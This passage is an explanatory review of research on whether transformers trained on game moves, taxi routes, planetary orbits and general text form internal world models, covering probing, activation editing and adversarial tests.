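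The linear result largely rules out the possibility that the probe, rather than the network, computed the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how much of the position one can predict from a simplified board on which no disc ever changes colour. The linear probe closed 92 per cent of the gap between that prediction and a perfect score, so the network must have worked out most of the colour changes. Interventions also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The episode also shows that negative results can mislead, since a probe can miss a representation if the researcher chooses the wrong labels.

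The network's internal representation of the board explains only part of its behaviour. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the correct board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the represented board still changed the predictions at that stage, which suggests that the network uses both the board and shortcuts. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu likewise found that Othello networks use the board only in certain layers and at certain game lengths, although even a one-layer network contained linear information about it. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the network also becomes less reliable late in the game, with the total probability it gives to illegal moves rising to 7.1 per cent by move 58.

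### Chess, and Othello with other networks

Random games are unusual data, and Nanda and colleagues had poor results when they tried the same methods on the network trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that this network had been trained on too few games. He trained transformers on 16 million human chess games, about 120 times as many as that network had, written in standard notation and read one character at a time. The larger transformer made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and beat the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish in 64 per cent of games. A linear probe identified the contents of 99.6 per cent of squares, compared with 74.7 per cent on an untrained network.

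Chess notation gives a network more information about the board than an Othello record does. "Nf3" means that a knight has moved to f3, though it doesn't specify where the knight came from. Karvonen also tested whether the network uses its representation of the board, by editing its activations to delete the piece it was about to move. On a board without that piece, 40.5 per cent of the network's moves were legal before the edit and 92.0 per cent were legal after it. The edit was less precise than those in the Othello experiments because it also blurred the network's representation of other pawns.

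The chess network also represented the players' skill. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy (69.3 per cent on an untrained network), although the training text contained only moves. A player's strength helps to predict the next move. Karvonen computed the average difference in activations between games by strong and weak players and added it to the network's activations while it played. In games that started from positions reached by 20 random moves, this raised its win rate against Stockfish from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. His explanation is that random moves look like beginners' play, and a network trained on prediction continues the game as beginners would. If so, its mistakes in such positions are partly imitation of weak players, and its results there understate how well it can play.

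In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven kinds of language model, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. Every model trained on all the random games had an error rate below 0.1 per cent. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent for those trained on random games and over 20 per cent for those trained on championship games. Earlier training on ordinary language usually made the models worse at Othello.

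The paper also reports up to 99 per cent accuracy in "unsupervised grounding" and presents this as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. Grounding normally means the connection between an internal state and the thing it is about, but Yuan and Søgaard measured the similarity between two models' activations. They found a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using information about which activations belonged to the same moves, and computed how similar the two sets then were. The scores in their table run from 72.6 to 97.2 per cent. This comparison doesn't involve the board, so two networks could agree because both had picked up the same surface statistics. The networks compared had also learned from only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still predicted an illegal move between 26.8 and 37.8 per cent of the time. The low error rates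 of all seven models after full training do show that Othello-GPT's success was not specific to one architecture, but the similarity scores add little to the case that such networks represent the board.

### A bag of rules of thumb

The main deflationary reading concerns how the network computes the board. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) looked for a general procedure and instead found many small rules, each tied to a few squares. One rule is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its estimate for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule ignores whose discs are on those squares, so it sometimes gives the wrong answer, which later layers correct. Other units respond to the number of moves played, which is useful because corners are rarely legal moves early in the game.

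The network also uses many separate rules to work out legal moves from the board. Lin and colleagues found units in three of the layers that together detect, almost perfectly, 75.2 per cent of the 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Short decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions about the board, described 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer well, but not the rest. When the researchers replaced some of the well-described units with the matching trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the units instead, its accuracy fell sharply.

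Some of the machinery is more general. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, describes a mechanism that carries the colour of each disc forward from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that changed the disc's colour. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that the network also stores the result in a shared format. An ordinary linear probe needs 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. They replaced these with one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f$ for each label, and wrote the whole board as

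$$B = \sum_{s} r_s f_{y(s)}^{\top},$$

where $y(s)$ is the label of square $s$. This probe was still 99 per cent accurate with little more than half as many adjustable numbers. Edits to the board in this format also changed the predicted moves as they should.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on two games at once, such as ordinary Othello and a variant in which a move removes trapped discs instead of changing their colour. The vectors that a probe found for ordinary Othello could edit the network's representation of the board in the variant nearly as well as the variant's own vectors. In another experiment, the two games had the same rules, but the second used scrambled names for the squares. The network's representations of the two games matched almost perfectly after one was rotated. If the network had learned only unrelated rules, each tied to particular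 tokens, there would be no reason to expect this match.

A network that uses a bag of heuristics can still have a world model in the weakest sense, because the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doesn't specify how a network arrives at its representation of the board. Readers who commented on the original post also doubted that a transformer could compute the board much more elegantly. The obvious method updates the board after each move, which takes up to 60 steps in sequence, but this network has only eight layers. One reader pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also makes a long series of local checks. If the program made all the checks at once, they would look like a mass of unrelated rules, even though a few lines of code had generated them.

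The reading is more convincing against the stronger senses of "world model", in which the model also represents how the state changes, because there is less evidence for these. Cao and colleagues fed illegal moves to Othello-GPT and used a linear probe on its activations to detect that a move was illegal and identify which rule it broke. They did not test whether the network uses this information. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the chess engine Leela represents good future moves and that in some positions its choice depends on these representations. But Leela receives the board as its input and was built to play well, so this is weak evidence about networks that learn from lists of moves.

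### Opponents that look for mistakes

If a network relies on rules that are usually right, there should be positions where those rules fail together. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for such positions in chess. They trained 24 networks, using six collections of games and four training methods. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the three largest collections made legal moves at least 99.75 per cent of the time. Each network then played Black against an adversary, a program that chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. The adversary succeeded if the network made an illegal move at any point in the game.

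It succeeded in 97.2 per cent of games against a network trained by next-token prediction on 10 million random games, and in nearly every game against many of the others. Against the network trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, it succeeded in just under 39 per cent. That network failed less often mainly because it kept to familiar kinds of play. When the games began with 20 random moves, the figure rose to 66.7 per cent, and with 60 it rose to 86.4 per cent. None of the 24 networks had learned the rules of chess well enough to follow them in every position.

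These percentages count games rather than moves, which makes the networks look worse than they are. A player who makes a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time will still make an illegal one in about 5 per cent of 50-move games, even without an opponent trying to cause errors. Several networks also failed abruptly when a game ran longer than any in their training data, which may have more to do with how transformers number their tokens than with chess. The fair human comparison is a person playing blindfold from a spoken list of moves, against an opponent who can tell which positions will confuse them. Balogh and Jelasity did not test people, but an illegal move in such a game would not prove that the player had no idea where the pieces were.

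They also conclude, in a more direct challenge, that in most of these networks the board a probe can read plays no causal role in the prediction. An adversary that tried to confuse the probe was much weaker than one that aimed directly at illegal moves. When the first adversary did force an illegal move from a network trained on one of the large collections, that move was usually illegal on the probe's board as well. The activations contained the right position, or one close enough to rule the move out, but the network made the move anyway. Training a network to report the board alongside its moves barely helped.

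This seems to contradict Karvonen, who used the same Lichess data and changed a network's moves by editing its internal board. The most likely explanation is that Balogh and Jelasity read only the last layer. In Karvonen's networks, the board was most accurate at layer 6 of 8 and layer 12 of 16. A network may use the board in its middle layers to work out the legal moves, and may no longer need it by the last layer. Balogh and Jelasity measured how the last layer's activations affect the probe and the prediction, but they didn't edit the board in earlier layers, so Karvonen's experiment is better evidence on whether networks use the board to choose moves. Balogh and Jelasity's results do show that a network with an accurate board can still fail to get from it to a legal move.

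### How far a board game resembles ordinary text

The interventions on Othello and chess networks show that next-token prediction can lead a network to represent the state of the board, which its input does not include, and to use that representation. They are weaker evidence about what a network learns from text about cities or illnesses.

Othello games and ordinary text differ in how much data they provide about a single subject. Twenty million games contain about 1.2 billion moves, all involving the same 64 squares and a handful of rules. In Yuan and Søgaard's experiments, models without earlier language training had error rates of 35.6 to 73.6 per cent after training on 2,000 random games, and still 7.7 to 16.3 per cent after two million. Ordinary text doesn't contain anything close to two million complete and accurate records of any one subject. However, it often states facts directly,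 such as that a museum is north of the river, while Othello records never include the colour of a disc.

A game is also closed, meaning that the moves completely determine the position. The result by Zhang and colleagues requires this, but ordinary text seldom allows it. The moves in the main Othello data were random, and Kori and Russo's conditions imply that this is the easiest case for learning what actions do. The championship games resemble text more closely, because people chose those moves for reasons. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues found that a network trained on championship games may predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board.

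## Experiments with networks trained on taxi routes and planetary orbits

The comparison of Othello openings comes from a study mainly about navigation, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers to predict a taxi's next turn and asked whether the models had learned the street map of Manhattan. Researchers can check every turn, as they can check every move in a board game. Because a city has many routes to the same corner, they can also run stricter tests than counting legal moves.

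The researchers' map has 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. They took pick-up and drop-off points from records of taxi rides, and wrote each journey as a start, a destination, a list of compass directions such as N, NE and SW, and an end marker. The networks never received the map. One training set contained 2.9 million shortest routes. Another contained 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers had randomly altered the street lengths to imitate traffic. The largest contained 91 million random walks through the streets to the destination.

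The networks trained on these routes did very well by the usual standards. They produced valid routes 96 to 99 per cent of the time when given starts and destinations that never appeared together in training. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route in 97 per cent of cases. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, meaning that a street led in that direction. A linear probe could identify the taxi's current junction from the last layer with 91 to 99 per cent accuracy.

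Vafa and colleagues argue that the share of legal moves can be a very weak test. Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

### Compression and distinction

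Their own tests look further ahead than one move. An invented street shows how they work. Four junctions, A, B, C and D, lie on a straight two-way street from west to east. At A the only legal move is E, at D the only legal move is W, and at B and C both are legal. (In the real tests the state also includes the taxi's destination, which this example ignores.)

The compression test checks whether a network treats histories that end in the same state as equivalent. Starting from A, the moves "E" and "E E W" both take the taxi to B, so the same continuations are legal after both. A network accepts a continuation, such as "E E", if it gives each move in it a probability above 1 per cent. It makes an error if it accepts a continuation after one history but not after the other. The compression score is the share of such pairs of histories on which the network makes no such error.

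The distinction test compares histories that end in different states, such as "E", which ends at B, and "E E", which ends at C. The same single moves are legal at both junctions, so a test of the next move can't show whether a network distinguishes them. A test of two moves can, because "E E" leads from B to D but runs off the end of the street from C. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from formal language theory, guarantees that for any two states that really differ, some continuation is legal from only one of them, though it may be long.

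The distinction test has two scores, recall and precision. Among continuations of up to two moves, only "E E" is legal from B and illegal from C. Suppose a network correctly accepts "E E" from B and rejects it from C, but also accepts "W" from B and wrongly rejects it from C. Its recall is 1 out of 1 because it found the only continuation that is legal from B and illegal from C. Its precision is 1 out of 2 because it identified two such continuations and only one was correct.

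Vafa and colleagues also tested how the network handles detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, their program replaced the network's move with the legal move the network rated least likely, while making sure the taxi could still arrive in under 100 moves. The table gives all the results as percentages.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 1% forced moves | With 10% | With 75% |
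|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10 | 35 | 20 | 66 | 6 | 0 |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 5 | 37 | 24 | 64 | 4 | 0 |
| Random walks | 50 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 51 |

When one move in every hundred was forced, a third of the routes from the networks trained on shortest paths failed. The network trained on random walks handled forced moves much better and told different states apart almost perfectly, but it still failed the compression test half the time.

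For the study's best-known result, Vafa and colleagues had the random-walk network generate routes for 6,400 pairs of starts and destinations, then drew the map those routes implied. Their algorithm kept the true junctions and added a false street only when a route could not otherwise fit the map. The resulting map was a tangle. Some streets that were supposed to run north-west ran east, and others would have to pass over the streets below. As a control, the researchers took correct routes and changed moves at random, as often as the network made errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map".

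### Inside the random-walk network

The tangled map is inferred from the network's routes, so it may not match what the network represents internally. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the same random-walk network and found an accurate map.

They averaged the network's activations over many visits to each junction and subtracted the average for all junctions. This gave each junction its own direction in activation space. To read the taxi's position, they found the junction whose average was closest to the current activations. At the best layer, this method correctly identified 99.6 per cent of junctions on at least 90 per cent of visits. In the 2024 study, a probe had already read the position about as accurately, so this result alone could not settle the dispute.

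Beckmann and colleagues also edited the network's activations. They chose pairs of junctions that were each one move from the same destination, but by different moves. When the taxi had reached one junction, they subtracted that junction's direction from the activations and added the other's. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network then chose the move that would have been right from the other junction. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in only 8 per cent of cases when the researchers used random junctions instead. The network was therefore using its representation of the taxi's position to choose the move.

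Streets determine how a move changes the taxi's position, so a network that represents them has a world model in the stronger sense. Beckmann and colleagues trained eight linear probes, one for each compass direction, to predict which junction a move in that direction would lead to. The probes were right for 89.2 per cent of legal moves from junctions that were not in their training data, including moves the taxi did not go on to make. In a separate intervention, the researchers inserted the network's internal direction for one junction, gave the network a move and measured which junction's direction grew most. For 76.6 per cent of streets, this was the junction at the other end.

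The network also represents the bearing of the destination, in what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. They could read the bearing with a median error of 18.1 degrees, and when they set the compass to a different bearing, the taxi went that way. Removing the compass left more than 99 per cent of moves legal, but the share of rides that arrived fell from 94 to 23 per cent for destinations 18 to 32 moves away. Staying on the streets and heading for the destination therefore depend on different parts of the network.

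The network mostly updates a running estimate of the taxi's position, although it could reread the full list of moves at every step. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, the researchers erased the position information from the activations at all earlier moves but kept the moves themselves. Their accuracy in reading the current position fell from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. Keeping the last six positions brought it back to 91.7 per cent.

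### How superposition causes wrong turns

Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the illegal moves to errors about where the taxi is on the map, rather than to flaws in the map itself.

The network has 1,600 activations per token at each layer but represents about 4,500 junctions as directions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to one another. Ninety per cent of the variation among them lies in just 244 dimensions. Storing more features than a network has dimensions, by using overlapping directions that can interfere with one another, is called superposition.

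Suppose the taxi is at junction P, and the activations carry a signal of strength 100 for P. The direction for junction Q overlaps with P's by 0.65, where 1 means identical. This interference produces a reading of 65 for Q, although the taxi is not there. Noise that adds more than 35 to the reading for Q, and nothing to the reading for P, makes Q look like the current position. If the signal for P drops to 40, the reading for Q drops to 26, and noise of just over 14 is enough.

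In the taxi network, the signal for the true junction weakens when the destination is far away and when the route so far is unlikely, and the noise grows as the ride gets longer. Training rides rarely combine these conditions, because they start a median of 9 moves from their destination. The rides behind the tangled map start a median of 32 moves away. In 5.4 per cent of the states in these rides, the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination, compared with 0.1 per cent in ordinary rides. Those states produced 57.4 per cent of the illegal moves. The control map ruled out errors scattered at random, but the network's errors cluster in particular situations and follow from particular confusions. This may be why the control map looked so much cleaner.

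Many confusions do no harm because the network tends to give similar directions to junctions with the same exits. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing (an affordance here is a move that a junction allows). On the invented street, the directions for B and C would overlap more with each other than with those for A and D. If the network registers C while the taxi is at B, it will predict E or W, and both are legal at B. The error matters only if it lasts, since a network that keeps placing the taxi one junction too far east will predict the end of the street too soon. Usually the positions from earlier moves correct the error first. The mistaken junction typically allowed all the same moves as the true one in slips from which the network recovered, but shared only a third of them in slips that led straight to an illegal move.

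### How much of the failure this explains

If misjudged positions cause the failures, supplying the right position should cure them. Beckmann and colleagues added the true junction's direction to the activations after every move. On rides like those behind the tangled map, the share with no illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, which removes about two thirds of the failures. But with forced detours on three quarters of the moves, success rose only from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, which removes about a quarter. (The 2024 study measured 51 per cent for the same network without help, on a smaller sample.)

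The edit acts on only one layer, so it may not fully restore the position signal. In about 11 per cent of detour rides, the remaining failure was that the network ended the ride in the wrong place, without making an illegal move. The network may therefore have weaknesses beyond the position signal.

Superposition explains less than the paper's emphasis on it suggests. In 29 per cent of illegal moves on ordinary long rides, and 49 per cent of those on detours, the position signal had become so weak that the junction with the strongest reading hardly overlapped with the true one. Beckmann and colleagues class these cases as "full corruption", separate from those in which overlap makes the wrong junction give the strongest reading. They know some of the conditions under which the signal fades, but not why training produced a network in which it does.

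Their explanation of the compression scores is more convincing. They inspected 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same junction and could read the correct junction from the activations after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures arose later, when the network predicted the moves that followed. A pair passes only if the predictions after its two routes agree on every move of 30 continuations. For the most distant destinations, these run to about 85 moves each, or some 2,500 predictions in all. When the researchers changed only the destination, the score fell from 98.3 per cent for destinations up to 4 moves away to 16.7 per cent for those more than 60 moves away. A high score can also mislead. Early in the training of a smaller network, compression reached 40 per cent when fewer than 2 per cent of its rides stayed on the streets, because the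 network could make the same wrong predictions after both routes.

The reanalysis found little evidence of a usable map in the networks trained on shortest routes. With the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7 per cent of junctions from the network trained on exact shortest routes and 17.1 per cent from the one trained with altered street lengths. Probes for the streets were right for 23.5 and 12.2 per cent of moves, respectively. A probe trained directly on position reached 92.3 per cent on the first network, so much of the information is there. But edits along that probe's directions redirected the next move in only a fifth of cases, which suggests that the network makes little use of the information in that form. Both networks do have a working sense of direction. Apparently that and knowledge of common routes are enough to find the shortest way across Manhattan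 if nobody interferes with the route.

Both papers are therefore partly right. Vafa and colleagues were wrong to infer from the tangled drawing that the random-walk network had no coherent map, but their other two networks do show that legal moves and short routes are poor evidence of one. They were also right that even the best network was fragile, though its failures after many detours may come from errors in tracking its current location rather than errors in its map.

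The kind of training route seems to matter most. Random walks reach out-of-the-way places and approach each junction from many sides, while predicting shortest routes requires a network to learn little about what lies off them. The random walks also contained about forty times as many tokens as the shortest routes, so both variety and quantity differ. Variety is the likelier explanation, because networks trained on the set with altered street lengths did no better on most measures than those trained on exact shortest routes, although the set was 14 times larger.

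### Training a network to predict its own next state

Changing the training task can also improve the map. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) added a second task to make a transformer gather everything relevant about a route into its current activations. A small extra network receives the transformer's final-layer activations and the next move, and predicts the final-layer activations after that move. Training adjusts both networks to reduce these prediction errors, and the transformer runs without the extra network afterwards.

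Teoh and colleagues prove that if a network performs both tasks perfectly, its activations at each step contain a belief state, meaning everything in the history that helps to predict the future. This is because the current activations are then enough to generate the rest of the ride. They determine the probabilities of the next move, together with the chosen move they determine the next activations, and the process repeats.

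On the Manhattan random walks, the added task raised compression from 65 to 71 per cent. It also raised the share of valid routes from 85 to 95 per cent when random legal moves replaced three quarters of the network's own. A network trained to predict the next eight moves instead of one also reached 95 per cent on these detours, but its compression did not improve, at 64 per cent. Longer training may also have helped. Teoh and colleagues went through the data six times, while the original study went through it once. Their ordinary next-token network reached 85 per cent on detours, compared with 74 per cent for the much larger network in the original study.

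Beckmann and colleagues compared two of these networks and found that the added task improved the map more than the driving. Street probes were right for 94.8 per cent of moves with the task and 81.9 per cent without it, and the network with the task misjudged its position less than half as often. But when the networks were forced to make the moves they rated least likely, the task raised the success rate only from 77.5 to 78.5 per cent.

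Predicting several moves ahead has its own drawback, because it can teach a network false shortcuts. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a very small model on two routes, from A through C to E and from B through D to E. When the model had to predict two steps ahead as well as one, it also strengthened a link from A to D, which neither route contained. C and D both lead to E, so training the model to predict E two steps after A reinforced a step from A to either one. Zhong and colleagues reduce these shortcuts by also training each prediction to match the internal state that the network later reaches, an idea similar to that of Teoh and colleagues.

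### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Streets have a finite number of junctions, and a network could learn them one by one. Physical laws are a harder case, because one short formula covers infinitely many situations. Johannes Kepler worked out in the early seventeenth century that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict its position. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force,

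$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two bodies and $r$ is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems that Kepler's ellipses don't cover.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer could learn the law of gravity from planetary orbits. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect ($R^2$ above 0.9999).

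The researchers then fine-tuned the network, training it further on a small set of examples, to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and the network's predictions at the other points were poor. In a larger experiment on thousands of simulated solar systems, they searched for the formula that best described the predicted strength of the force. Five samples of these systems produced five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. They also tested a simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and copied its answers from the most similar known cases. The same search recovered Newton's law from this program's predictions every time.

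The network clearly failed to apply Newton's law, but the strange formulas are weaker evidence than they appear. A formula search always returns a formula, and if the predictions are bad, it can easily return different meaningless formulas for different samples of them. The comparison also favoured the simple program. A planet's own mass affects the force on it but has almost no effect on its path, so the full force can't be calculated from the path alone. The researchers therefore included the known forces at two points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. A physicist could use these to calculate the unknown mass, but the network had to learn from them during fine-tuning, while the simple program was given the mass.

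Vafa and colleagues also gave the task to three general language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models received ten known values for each of five orbits, with no hint that the values were forces. Most of the models' answers were poor too. These models date from 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them.

### The inductive-bias probe

The force experiment is one application of a more general method called the inductive-bias probe. A few examples never determine a rule, so any learner has to fill in the rest, and its inductive bias is its tendency to do so in one way rather than another. The probe trains a network on new tasks and examines what it learns, to test whether it fills in the rest according to the true state of the world. Despite its name, the probe doesn't read the network's activations.

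On the invented street, a researcher might label junctions A and C with 1 and junctions B and D with 0, then fine-tune a network on a few histories with these labels. A network that learns in terms of junctions should give the same answer for "E" and "E E W", which both end at B, even if it saw only one of them. The researcher repeats this many times, each time starting from the original network with a new random labelling. One score measures how consistently histories that end in the same state get the same answer. The other measures how often histories that end in different states get different answers, since a network that always answered 1 would otherwise look perfect. On both scores, 0 means no better than chance and 1 is the maximum.

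Vafa and colleagues ran this test on a nearly identical street, a line with two to five positions. With five positions, a transformer that predicted legal moves perfectly scored 0.48 for treating inputs with the same state alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart. Older recurrent networks and some newer related designs scored higher. For orbits, where the state varies continuously, they fine-tuned the network on 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

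The paper's results on Othello are less one-sided than its conclusion. A transformer trained on Othello moves scored no better on the probe than one that started from random weights. But when both learned to predict which player had more discs on the board, the first was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the second 75.4 per cent. Training on moves had taught the network something about the board that helped it in a new task, although the probe's small random labellings did not reveal it.

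### What the orbit network had learned

Later studies offer two explanations for the wrong forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to the way the network received its data. The original study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as those for distant ones, so the network had to learn which intervals were close together. It learned this only roughly. The best linear prediction of a coordinate from the trained network's token vectors had an $R^2$ of 0.86. Without accurate positions, the network can't accurately calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

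Liu and colleagues trained their own transformers on actual coordinates in a simplified version of the task, adding some noise to make the networks robust. When a network was given the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it was given only the last two positions, the probes recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). The network given 100 positions had learned a Keplerian model, based on the shape of the orbit, and its predictions were more accurate.

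The finding about Newton is weaker than it sounds. Over a short interval $\Delta t$, a planet's next position is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\mathbf{a}_t$ is the acceleration that gravity causes. A network that sees only $\mathbf{r}_t$ and $\mathbf{r}_{t-1}$ can't predict the next position without in effect working out $\mathbf{a}_t$, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. By the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, this representation of force is hardly emergent, because the output almost contains it. The finding about Kepler is more interesting. An ellipse is a compact and correct description of the whole orbit, and nothing in a single next position states it. A network that represents one has a world model, though not the one the researchers were looking for. Kepler had no correct law of force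 either.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, attribute the failure to fine-tuning. They repeated the orbit experiment but used a linear probe to read the force from the network without changing it. On solar systems unlike those in training, the probe's readings followed the inverse-square law with a correlation above 0.90. After fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05. Fine-tuning had made the network discard quantities that change along the orbit, such as speed and distance from the sun, and rely on constants such as mass. On this account, the original network contained information about the force, but the fine-tuning used to test for it destroyed that information.

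This fits the results of Liu and colleagues better than it might seem. Force depends on distance, so any network that tracks a planet's elliptical orbit will contain much information about force, as their long-view network did. A correlation of 0.90 doesn't show that the network uses force to predict the orbit, or that it represents force as a quantity distinct from distance.

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues found that fine-tuned networks were especially likely to give the same answer for different states that allowed the same next moves. They suggested that the networks represent only enough of the state to tell which moves are legal. In their reanalysis of the taxi network, Beckmann and colleagues found that it also groups junctions by their exits, yet they could read nearly every junction separately and change the next move by editing its representation. Such grouping therefore does not show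 that the finer distinctions are missing. A network like this might do badly on the inductive-bias probe even if its map were accurate, because it would generalize most easily from a few labelled examples to junctions with similar exits.

The reanalysis applies much less to the orbits, which have no legal moves to group by. It gives a general reason not to infer a missing representation from a failed task, but Beckmann and colleagues studied no network trained on physics, and an accurate street map in one transformer is not evidence of a law of gravity in another. The inductive-bias probe directly measures how a network learns a new task from a few examples. Anyone who tried to fine-tune the orbit network for other physics problems would have run into the failure the probe found, whatever the network's activations contained beforehand.

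## Decoding places and dates inside general language models

Unlike the networks trained on taxi routes or orbits, a general language model trains on trillions of words on all kinds of subjects, and nobody can write down the full state of the world that this text describes. Places and dates are easier to check because every town has a latitude and longitude, and most famous dead people have a known year of death. Researchers can try to decode these from a model's activations and compare the results with the true values.

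In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) decoded places and dates from Llama 2, a family of open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They ran names such as "Caspian Sea" and "Cleopatra" through each model, recorded the activations at the last token of the name, and trained a linear probe to predict the coordinates or the date from them. Their two largest collections held 39,585 places around the world and 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. Smaller ones covered places in the United States and New York City, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of newspaper headlines.

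They measured the probe's accuracy on names left out of its training with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2},$$

where $y_i$ is the true latitude, longitude or year, $\hat y_i$ is the prediction, and $\bar y$ is the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that gives the average every time scores 0, and a probe that does worse than this scores below 0.

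For the 70-billion-weight model, $R^2$ was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.84 for the historical figures, but only 0.36 for New York City, where most of the places are obscure. Larger models scored higher, and accuracy rose through roughly the first half of the layers. A nonlinear probe did hardly any better than a linear one. Asking the model where the place was also made little difference, so the location could be decoded even when the model wasn't asked for it. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models have the "basic ingredients of a world model", but did not claim to have found one in the stronger senses.

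They also raised the possibility that the network represents only which country each place is in. The probe could then learn a latitude and longitude for every country from its training examples and put each place at the middle of its country. The result would look like a map, but its geometry would come from the probe rather than the network.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Guessing would give 50 per cent. For the largest model, the error rose from 7 per cent to 16 per cent when the place's country was left out. The probe tended to put a left-out country in the right direction but not at the right point. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents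 position, since it might also represent larger regions that cross borders.

### The same probes on static word embeddings

Llama 2 is an old model, but people still infer from successful probes that a model represents the world. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis on the same places and historical figures, but replaced the network's activations with static word embeddings, which record only which words a word tends to occur with. Each name was represented by the average of its words' vectors. The vector for "Canary Islands" is therefore halfway between those for "canary" and "islands", and in one set of embeddings, which ignores capital letters, the vector for "canary" also reflects what people write about birds.

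Even so, the static embeddings reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with published figures of 0.88 to 0.91 and 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama 2. Barenholtz also ran the probes on two language models. The smallest Llama 2 scored 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death, and Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model trained on much less text, scored 0.74 and 0.70.

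The words with vectors most similar to those of place names suggest how this works. Eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", western places to the names of American universities, and southern places to "dengue" and "mozambican". People use different words when they write about different parts of the world, and a probe can add up many of these small differences to estimate location, even though none of the words contains a coordinate.

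The networks still do much better than averaged words because of the processing in their layers. When Barenholtz averaged each network's starting vectors, before any layer had changed them, $R^2$ was only 0.52 to 0.60. The layers mostly add information about the right country or century.

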